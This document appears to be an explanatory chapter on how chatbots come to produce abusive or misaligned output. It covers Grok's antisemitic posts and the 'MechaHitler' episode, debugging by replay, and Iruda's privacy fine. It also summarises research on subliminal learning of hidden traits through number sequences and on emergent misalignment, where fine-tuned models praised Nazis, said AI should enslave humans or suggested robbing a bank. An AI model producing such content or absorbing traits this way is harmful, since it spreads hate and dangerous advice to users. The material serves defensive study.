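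Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes a simpler test, run after the incident. The correspondent asked Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini whether people should be careful around Jews, and all three answered without hate. When she told them to take on "an edgy, white nationalist tone", Grok's answer changed. The test shows how much one instruction about tone can change an answer without any retraining. It doesn't confirm xAI's diagnosis, because her instruction came from a user and was far more explicit than xAI's three lines.

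### Testing xAI's account

The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within hours of the update. But the published instructions had changed only days earlier, over the weekend, and NPR and Czopek connected the outburst with that weekend. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the instructions xAI revised after the incident still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with solid evidence. xAI evidently didn't think the line about such claims was the main problem. That line may still have made the three older lines more harmful, but outsiders can't tell.

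On 9 July, Musk instead emphasized the role of users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* also quotes him blaming a "system prompt regression", a fault in Grok's instructions that let people get it to say "crazy things". Users did steer some of the worst exchanges. One asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with people who celebrated children's deaths in the Texas floods, and Grok named Hitler. But Engadget reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references without such prompting.

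The two explanations imply different fixes. If users manipulated Grok, xAI could train or instruct it to refuse more requests. That would do little if Grok picked up its tone from posts that contained no request.

On 12 July Musk wrote, in a post quoted by Maginative, that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was writing about the general difficulty of keeping Grok away from two political extremes, rather than specifically about the 16 hours. His post is still hard to reconcile with xAI's earlier statement that the underlying model wasn't to blame. But they could both be true, because the weights determine what a model is able to write, and the instructions affect when it writes it.

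Grok generated its own explanation, that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. The Forward rightly warned that this might be only an inference about what a correct answer would look like. A chatbot has information about what its developers changed only if it is in the training data or context, so asking it why it insulted someone is a poor way to investigate.

A group of House members asked Musk in July why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data and weights. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August. According to Jewish Insider, she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said that it had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She also wrote that other services using the same model were unaffected. This last point would be good evidence for xAI's account if the company published those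 services' replies to the same hostile threads.

A separate letter of 21 July, published by the U.S. Senate (2025), focused on testing. Senators and House members asked what checks xAI runs before updates, and whether any had shown signs of antisemitism. They also reminded Musk that in May xAI had blamed a comment doubting the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust on an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompt without review. Senator Jacky Rosen, who co-led the letter, later said that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions" (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*).

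In her reply to the House members, Lim wrote that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update and had now added further pre-release tests. She also called the July update unintended, so it is unclear whether the evaluations missed the problem or never covered the code that caused it. A review of the published prompt might well have missed the problem too, because the three lines came from old code.

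Nobody appears to have independently tested the system that ran on 7 and 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues' data can't substitute for such a test, because their classifier found no identity attacks among Grok's replies, although the posts about Jewish surnames plainly were identity attacks. xAI had deleted many of the offensive posts, and the classifier may have missed others, since a phrase like "every damn time" contains no slur. The researchers call their toxicity rate a lower bound.

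Outsiders can probably no longer repeat xAI's experiments, because they would need the old instructions and Grok 3, which Grok 4 replaced on 9 July. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 with the same conversations on Grok 4.3 in July 2026. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, whereas Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. The study showed that Grok's behaviour had changed but could not determine why, and by then Grok 3 was no longer available.

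xAI's explanation is therefore plausible, and its proposed mechanism has some outside support. The claim that these three lines were the main cause still rests on experiments whose results only xAI has seen.

### The same word from a different source

Within days, Grok used the word "MechaHitler" again. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname and searched the internet when somebody asked for one. The search found the viral meme about the earlier incident, and Grok answered "MechaHitler". The offensive word came from retrieved web pages, some of which existed only because of what Grok had posted the week before.

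xAI responded by changing the instructions again. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces one of that week's additions, "You never parrot the crap from context." It is an odd rule for a bot that has to use its context to answer anything, and it treats instructions as the remedy for bad search results. The two faults look alike to a user, but removing the old tone instructions wouldn't have fixed the search results.

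### Finding the cause of a change in language

If the kitchen-appliance retailer's agent starts insulting customers on a Monday afternoon, a few hours after the weekly update, staff should first save the full context of every bad reply, including the instructions, the conversation, the retrieved passages, any memory notes and any tool results. They also need the previous version of the agent, with its own instructions, code and copy of the document store. If the old version searches today's documents, a bad new article could make it appear faulty too.

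The staff then send the same customer messages to both versions. They have to repeat each message many times because a model's replies are partly random. If one reply in 50 contains an insult on average, the chance of seeing no insults is 36% in 50 replies and less than 2% in 200. Some messages should be angry, since the chatbots in the Virginia Tech experiment rarely insulted polite users even after training on abuse.

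Counting insults is enough to detect a large difference. For subtler changes, Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that compares whole sets of replies. A program converts each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists for each version. It then calculates

s = cos(μ_old, μ_new)

where μ_old and μ_new are the two averages and *s* is close to 1 if the versions answer alike. Next, it shuffles the replies to each question between the two versions and recalculates *s*, and it does this many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. Below 0.05, Kröger and Barkett conclude that the versions differ.

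They tried this on Grok 4 with 50 pairs of system prompts. The prompts differed in 37 pairs and were identical in 13, and the test classified all 50 correctly. The test shows only that the answers have changed, so someone still has to read them to see whether they got worse.

If both of the retailer's versions insult customers at the same rate, the weakness was there before the update, and an unusual message has exposed it. DPD could have checked this by sending Beauchamp's requests to its previous version. If neither version reproduces the insults, the replay has probably left something out, such as a live answer from the delivery partner's chatbot. If only the new version insults people, something in the update caused the problem.

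To find out what, the staff change one part of the new version at a time, and put it back before changing the next.

| Change to the new version | If the insults stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old instructions | The new instructions are necessary for the fault | The new instructions aren't needed to produce it |
| Remove the retrieved text | At least one document contributes, and removing documents singly will show which | The cause lies elsewhere, or another part can produce the fault as well |
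| Empty the memory | Notes from earlier sessions contribute | The notes aren't needed to produce it |
| Make all three changes together | The cause is among these three parts | Suspect the weights, the code or a missing filter |

Suppose 60 of 200 replies from the new version contain an insult, compared with one of 200 from the old version. Restoring the old instructions reduces the number to two, removing the retrieved text reduces it to three, and clearing the memory reduces it only to 58. Most of the insults therefore come from the new instructions and a retrieved document acting together. If xAI is right, Grok's trouble in July followed the same pattern, with posts in the thread in place of the document. The retailer should fix both the instructions and the document, because another hostile document could set off the same problem, and this one could still do harm under different instructions.

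Sometimes no single change stops the insults, but making all three together does. This can happen when the agent has copied an insult from a help article into its memory, because either copy is enough for the agent to repeat it. The staff can then restore the parts one by one and see which ones bring the insults back.

If the insults continue even with all three parts changed, the staff should next load the old weights into the new system. If that stops the insults, the fault came in with the new weights, and the staff should look at what the model learned from during the update. If it doesn't, they should examine the code and the filters, where DPD's fault may have been. The retailer can return its customers to the old version during the search.

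## Chatbots trained on social-media posts and private messages

Training data can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it. Companies don't want their support agents to write to customers the way people write to close friends or to strangers on social media. A chatbot trained on private messages and social-media posts can pick up insults and prejudices as well as slang.

### Iruda

Iruda, or Lee Luda, was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. According to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, but Scatter Lab suspended it the following month amid complaints about offensive language against sexual minorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* also mentions complaints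 about racist and ableist language.

Scatter Lab made Iruda for everyday chat, not customer service, but any firm with a large chat archive could build a bot the same way. The company already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed the emotions in people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. It also built a database of about 100 million messages from women in their twenties, and Iruda replied to users by selecting one of them.

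Si, Backes and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, distinguish chatbots that select their replies in this way from those that generate new text. The selection usually amounts to

r* = argmax s(c, r), for all r in D

where *c* is the conversation so far, *D* is the database, and *s* is a score for how well a stored message *r* would fit as the next reply. The chatbot sends *r\**, the message with the highest score. A message can fit well and still be offensive. If a user mentions gay people, a slur that somebody once sent to a friend in a similar conversation may score higher than a polite message about something else.

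A chatbot like this can't generate new insults, so its developers can clean it up by deleting offensive messages from *D*, but those messages are hard to find. If only one message in 10,000 were offensive, a database of 100 million would contain 10,000 of them, and a classifier with 95% recall would still miss 500. Context also matters, because "I can't stand them" is harmless in a chat about wasps but hateful in a chat about immigrants.

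### What the app users had agreed to

In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight violations of the country's privacy law. Users of the two apps had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The commission decided this was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed from those words that Scatter Lab would use their KakaoTalk messages to develop and run a chatbot.

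The commission also found that Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training. The company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. It had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

A Seoul court took a similar view of the consent in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymized the data well enough and that the training counted as scientific research. It awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal.

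Scatter Lab's problems with consent and offensive language both arose because it took messages that people had written for one reader and showed them to hundreds of thousands. Asking properly for consent might also have reduced the offensive language, since people who know that strangers will read their messages will probably hold some of them back.

Koo reported in January 2021, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, that Scatter Lab had decided to discard both the database and the trained model once the official investigations were over. Deleting the database would not have changed the model's weights, so a relaunched Iruda would need a newly trained model as well as new replies.

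### Training on posts from X

Social-media posts are public, so a firm can collect them without running an app like Science of Love. Si and colleagues tested TwitterBot, a chatbot fine-tuned on Twitter data, by sending it comments from other sites. When the comments came from a politics forum on Reddit, 3.55% of its replies were toxic, compared with 2.01% for a small version of BlenderBot. In 1.46% of all exchanges, TwitterBot gave a toxic reply to a comment that wasn't toxic. But BlenderBot had the higher rate of toxic replies to comments from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The two bots also differed in size, and both had first been trained on Reddit text, so the comparison can't show how much of the toxicity came from Twitter.

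Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, isolated the effect of the posts better by training the same models on different selections from X (formerly Twitter). They drew on a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on popularity and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. The second was based on content. GPT-4o mini labelled posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or showing off, and as high-quality if they were accurate or thoughtful. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

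The team trained four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, one from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained each model to predict the next token in 1.22 million tokens of posts, repeating the data three times. Each junk post had fewer than 30 tokens, so there were more than 40,000 of them, which would fit easily into the kitchen-appliance retailer's weekly batch of 100,000 records. The team then briefly instruction-tuned the models, which means training them on examples of requests and good answers.

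The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the popularity-and-length definition. All scores run from 0 to 100. The science score is the percentage of difficult school science questions that the model answered correctly when asked to reason step by step. The long-text score measures how well the model finds and combines information in a long passage. The risk score, which GPT-4o assigned, measures how far the model goes along with harmful requests. The last two columns come from a multiple-choice personality test based on everyday situations.

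| Share of junk posts | Science | Long text | Risk | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 28.3 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 75.7 |

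The fair baseline is the model trained only on control posts, because even those posts changed the original model. Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of junk rose. The model gave most of its wrong answers without reasoning first, perhaps because short posts rarely contain an argument. The risk score barely changed at 20% junk, was much higher at 50%, and then stayed about level.

The personality scores call for more caution. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 even with no junk, and it was lower at 50% junk than at 0%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was only slightly higher with junk (1.1) than with control posts (0.3). Llama was the most sensitive of the four models.

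With the content-based definition, the differences between junk and control posts were generally smaller. Llama's science score dropped from 76.6 to 67.7 after training only on junk, but replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality posts prevented the drop. The risk score was nearly the same after training on junk (84.4) as after training on posts that GPT-4o mini had judged to be good (83.8).

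### An ordinary sample of posts

The researchers also tested randomly chosen posts, which are more relevant to a retailer because it wouldn't deliberately collect viral junk. Llama scored 66.8 on science after training on these posts and 66.6 after training on the same amount of ordinary web text. Its long-text score was 76.4 with the posts and 90.3 with web text, and its risk score, where higher is worse, was 83.1 with the posts and 75.2 with web text. Random posts were therefore no worse than web text for reasoning, but they did more damage to the model's handling of long texts and its resistance to harmful requests.

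Part of the damage seems to come from continuing to train a finished model on almost any raw text. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning even on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A support team that trains its agent on posts to teach it this week's slang could also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever the posts contain.

None of these tests measured whether the models insulted people. The risk score measures whether they obeyed harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that posts from X make a support agent abusive. Most of the junk wasn't abusive either. The popular short posts had an average toxicity score of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a filter that removed posts scoring 0.5 or higher would have left at least about nine-tenths of them.

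More instruction tuning only partly repaired the model. Xing and colleagues took the Llama model that had trained only on popular short posts and increased its instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk. This narrowed the gap with the original model from 20 points to 17.3 on science, from 22.9 to 9 on long text, and from 27.4 to 17.4 on risk. Not all of the remaining gap comes from junk, since training on control posts had also left the model slightly worse than the original. Further training on clean web text or on the control posts helped less than instruction tuning.

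Prevention worked better. When the researchers made the weight adjustments ten times smaller, a model trained only on junk scored 87.6 on long text instead of 71.0. But it also learned less from the posts, which partly defeats the purpose of the update.

### Who posts about a company

Customers with a complaint have more reason to post about a company than satisfied customers do, so the posts are not a random sample of customer opinion. This is *sampling bias*, the distortion that results when some members of a group are more likely than others to end up in the data.

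Suppose the retailer had 11,000 customers last month, of whom 1,000 had a problem. One in five of these posted about it, and 30% of their posts were hostile. Only one in a hundred of the satisfied customers posted, and 1% of those posts were hostile. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Had a problem | Satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Posts | 200 | 100 | 300 |
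| Hostile posts | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Weight of each post | 5 | 100 | |
| Weighted posts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Weighted hostile posts | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Of the 300 collected posts, 61 (20.3%) are hostile. To correct for the bias, the retailer weights each post by 1 divided by the probability that a customer in that group posts. A post from a customer with a problem then represents five people, and one from a satisfied customer represents a hundred. The weighted share of hostile posts is 400 out of 11,000, or 3.6%, less than a fifth of the unweighted share.

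The corrected figure of 3.6% is still rough. The single hostile post from a satisfied customer accounts for a quarter of the weighted hostile posts, and if that person had been polite, the estimate would have been 2.7%. The method also assumes that customers who post resemble those in their group who don't. The angriest of the 1,000 were probably the most likely to post, in which case 3.6% is too high.

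Repeating each satisfied post a hundred times in the training data would be unwise, because the model might memorize it. The retailer could instead keep all 100 satisfied posts and draw ten at random from the other 200. On average, four of these 110 posts would be hostile, again 3.6%. The data still wouldn't be safe, since even 1% did some harm in the Virginia Tech experiment.

Picking the posts with the most likes can add another bias, toward negative sentiment. In Xing and colleagues' data, popular short posts averaged 0.175 for negative sentiment, compared with 0.058 for long posts that nobody had reacted to. Length may explain some of this difference. Removing every negative post would be a poor remedy. Under the content-based definition, the high-quality posts were on average more negative than the junk, because they included long, critical comments about politics. A customer's careful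 explanation of why a kettle leaks would probably be negative too, and it's one of the most useful things a support agent could learn from.

### Recognizing abuse without learning to write it

An agent that has never encountered angry or vulgar text may also misunderstand customers who write that way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a series of billion-parameter models from scratch on the same clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognizing toxic statements.

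Up to a point, training on 4chan text also made the model's own writing more toxic. Its toxicity score, out of 100, was 41.4 without 4chan text and 49.5 when 4chan supplied 10% of the training data. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, the model trained with 4chan text was the less toxic one, scoring 27.5 against 38.9.

Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model represents concepts. They treat each concept *i*, such as toxicity, as a direction *vᵢ* in the model's internal activations, with length 1, and define its entanglement as

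Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i

If *Eᵢ* is close to 1, the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with that of another concept, so suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a very small test model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. A model trained on many examples of abuse may similarly represent abuse more distinctly, making it easier to suppress.

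This doesn't justify putting raw social-media posts into an update. In the 4chan experiment, the model was trained on toxic text first and detoxified afterwards. A retailer does the reverse when it takes a model that its developer has already made safe and trains it on hostile text, which is how LLaMA-2-Chat became abusive.

A change to the training formula can separate recognizing abuse from writing it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, label each token *xᵢ* in a document as toxic (lᵢ = 1) or not (lᵢ = 0), and the training program then minimizes

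L = −Σᵢ [(1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + lᵢ f(xᵢ)]

The first term is the ordinary training formula, where *p* stands for the model's probabilities, and it applies only to harmless tokens. In the simplest version, *f* is zero, so the model isn't trained to produce the toxic tokens, but they stay in the context. If a post reads "Only an idiot needs help descaling a kettle. Use vinegar and rinse twice," training makes the second sentence more likely after the first without making the first more likely. In a stricter version, *f* is log(1 − p), which makes the toxic tokens less likely.

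Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered most toxic text out of its training data. They continued its training on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. Models trained with either version of the method recognized toxic comments better than a model trained on the same documents in the usual way, and they wrote significantly less toxic text. The original model wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing it. Training on only the harmless sentences from those documents didn't improve recognition, which supports the view that a model must be trained on toxic text to recognize it.

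To measure recognition, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. The result shows that the model has the information, but not that it would calm an angry customer. Ignoring toxic tokens also works only if there is harmless text left to learn from. A post that consists only of an insult has none, while a support log also contains the staff's reply.

The same technique can keep names out of replies, which matters for data like Scatter Lab's. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors, using the simplest version of the formula to ignore their names. The model used an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. It still answered 20.8% of the questions about these authors completely correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training. A chatbot trained this way on private messages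 might rarely name anyone, but a user who already knew a name could still get answers about that person.

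## Chatbots trained on another chatbot's output

Chatbots are usually more polite than people on X, so a firm worried about its customers' language might train its agent on another chatbot's replies instead. Engineers call this *distillation*. The model that writes the examples is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

Firms usually train one chatbot on another's output to save money. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho et al., 2026) explains that they want a cheap student model to do what a stronger or more expensive teacher can do. The kitchen-appliance retailer could have a large model write 10,000 answers about kettles far faster than its staff could. If it were replacing an old chatbot, it might train the new one on the old one's logs so that customers would hardly notice the change. It could also train on the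 logs of its delivery partner's chatbot, which it already receives every Monday.

### Faults that anyone could read

If the partner's chatbot has been insulting customers, the student learns those insults just as it would learn abuse planted by users. The training data can contain far more of the chatbot's insults than planted abuse, because one faulty chatbot may talk to thousands of people a week.

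False policies spread in the same way. Suppose the partner's chatbot tells everyone to report a damaged parcel within 24 hours, when the retailer allows 30 days. A human team would probably get this right some of the time, but a chatbot can make the same mistake in every conversation, leaving no correct answers in the logs to offset it. Even if the retailer's agent retrieves a help article with the right deadline, it may still give the wrong one it learned in training.

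### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a much stranger effect in *Subliminal Learning*. A student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For one of the traits, a love of wolves, it went like this:

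1. The researchers instructed the teacher to love wolves.
2. They asked it to continue sequences of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program threw out every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and collecting 100 answers to each.

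The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The student mentioned them in up to 50.4%, although it had trained only on numbers.

The result depended heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The students that reached 50.4% were trained and tested with the default prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9%. When they tested those same students with the Qwen prompt, it was 0.9%, so a test that used only that prompt would have found nothing unusual.

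Other experiments found smaller effects. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested several favourite animals on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability that the student would begin its answer with the teacher's animal. Training on the teacher's number sequences raised this probability by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with only 0.03 points for control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. Results varied widely between models, from a gain of 9.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a slight drop in the smallest model.

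The effect also occurs with more ordinary text than number lists, which look nothing like support logs. Yanagisawa and colleagues had teachers write solutions to school maths problems and kept only the correct ones that didn't mention the animal. The average gain was 3.3 points, and in Google's Gemma 3 4B it was 13.3. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to students in eight new kinds of training task.

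### Why teacher and student need the same base model

A GPT-4.1 teacher can pass on a trait to a GPT-4.1 student, for example, according to a Nature Asia press release on the published version of Cloud and colleagues' study. The effect is usually weak or absent between unrelated models.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input *x*, the teacher's output now differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* contains the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher on *x*, its own weights change in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

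Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step goes either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. This holds whether *x* is a question about wolves or a list of numbers. It isn't guaranteed if the student starts with different weights from the teacher, because the student then has a different *J*.

The argument assumes tiny changes and a student that copies the teacher's output probabilities directly. Real students train over many steps, usually only on text the teacher wrote. The formula also doesn't predict the size of the effect, and it represents the trait as a change in the teacher's weights. In Nief's experiment, the teacher's weights never changed, because the trait came from an instruction.

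Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at this second case. They ran the original model on the same prompts with and without the trait instruction and averaged the difference in its internal activations:

v_teacher = E[h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Here *h* stands for the activations and E for the average over the prompts *x*. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, but training on a neutral teacher's numbers did not. When Blank and colleagues undid the shift along that direction, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. On this account, the trait doesn't carry over to an unrelated model because different models represent the same concept with different directions.

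This matters to the retailer because only a few companies supply the models behind most support agents. Its agent and the partner's chatbot could easily have the same base model, so the retailer should ask the partner which one it uses. A different base model lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites research in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. A support log is closer to that case than a list of numbers is, because it covers a broader range.

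### Would it happen in a normal update?

That depends partly on how the retailer trains its agent. Nief's team used LoRA, a common and cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For each weight matrix W₀ the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, the rank *r* is their width, and α controls the size of the change. The wolf preference was strongest at medium ranks: 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. It disappeared when the team trained all the weights, which is why they call the effect an artifact of LoRA. This is less reassuring than it sounds, given how many firms use LoRA.

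Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect was usually absent when they trained all the weights. They could produce it by adding a penalty that limits how far training changes the model, and more training data strengthened it.

Yanagisawa and colleagues, however, used a penalty to suppress the effect. Their training program minimizes

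L = L_task + λ(t) · D(original model, student)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and *D* measures how far the student's predictions have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. With maths solutions, this reduced the average gain in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.85. The student's maths score improved almost as much as without the penalty, by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Rewording the prompts in the training data was less reliable, and many students acquired the preference anyway.

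Nobody has yet reconciled the two results. A moderate limit on training may promote the trait, while a strict limit at the start blocks it. This would resemble the pattern with LoRA ranks, where the middle of the range was worst. A retailer should test the finished model whether or not it was trained with a penalty.

Adding clean data does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a student model trained only on the affected examples never showed the teacher's trait. After the researchers mixed in ordinary examples of the same kind, the student showed the trait in 72% of its answers, but only when the prompt shared a feature with the affected examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast taught the student to connect the trait with that feature. Anyone who checks a partner's logs by training a test model on them alone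 could therefore miss a trait that appears when the real model is trained on those logs mixed with ordinary data.

### Bad answers on one subject

A second line of research starts with training data that is plainly bad, but only in one narrow way. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful advice, praised Nazi ideology, said that AI should enslave humans, or did something comparable in 20% of its answers. The original model never did this, and with the newer GPT-4.1 the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

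Training on secure code didn't cause this, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

The researchers also ran an experiment closer to distillation. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on the results with that instruction removed. The new model also gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions that resembled the training data. Training on numbers from a model with a helpful prompt, or with no prompt, had almost no such effect. But the researchers hadn't filtered the sequences for meaning, and they often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so the result isn't clear evidence that a trait can pass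 through unrelated data.

For a support agent, wrong advice is a more realistic problem than insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong answers about any one subject were enough to cause broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder to spot.

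### How much bad data, and how much repair

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad answers, the model still passed their test, but an internal feature they associate with toxic characters was already clearly more active. These percentages are only a rough guide, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some bad examples contribute much more to the problem than others.

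Measured misalignment also depends on how the questions are asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when the researchers asked for answers as Python code, the rate with only 20% insecure code was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

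They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, one-fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Similarly, the chatbots in the Virginia Tech experiment stayed polite until somebody was rude to them.

A little retraining seemed at first to repair the model that Wang's team had trained on insecure code. After 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, its misalignment score dropped to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, though this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours didn't return completely to their original level.

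Two later studies suggest that the repair is less complete than it seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation. It then did well on standard questions, but when asked for Python formatting it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that request. That rate is low, but a support agent answering 10,000 customers a week would give misaligned answers to about 41 of them.

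In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that quick recovery may partly be an illusion. Training on 40 good answers about personal finance seemed enough to realign a Qwen model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, so it's hard to tell how far this applies to Wang's result.

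Measured rates of misalignment are uncertain because another language model usually scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can produce quite different rates when the judging model or the threshold changes, and that the usual test can confuse malice with a general loss of ability. The large gaps between models trained on good data and those trained on bad data are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

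### The partner's logs

All of these results come from laboratory experiments. Researchers chose the traits and wrote the bad advice, or had models write it, so the results aren't evidence that any company's support agent has gone wrong in this way. The closest thing to a real case in these studies involves a version of GPT-4o without safety training that OpenAI used for internal evaluations. Wang and colleagues discovered that it sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't asked about it. They think this was probably an unintended result of training the model to answer every request, and they don't trace it to another chatbot's output.

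Suppose that 10,000 of the retailer's 100,000 weekly records come from the delivery partner's chatbot. Of these, 200 contain an insult, 300 give the wrong deadline for reporting damage, and 50 tell customers to rinse a kettle while it's plugged in. These numbers are invented. If the retailer's toxicity classifier has a recall of 66%, like the one at Virginia Tech, it will remove about 132 of the records with insults and leave 68. It will probably remove none of the other 350, because they are polite.

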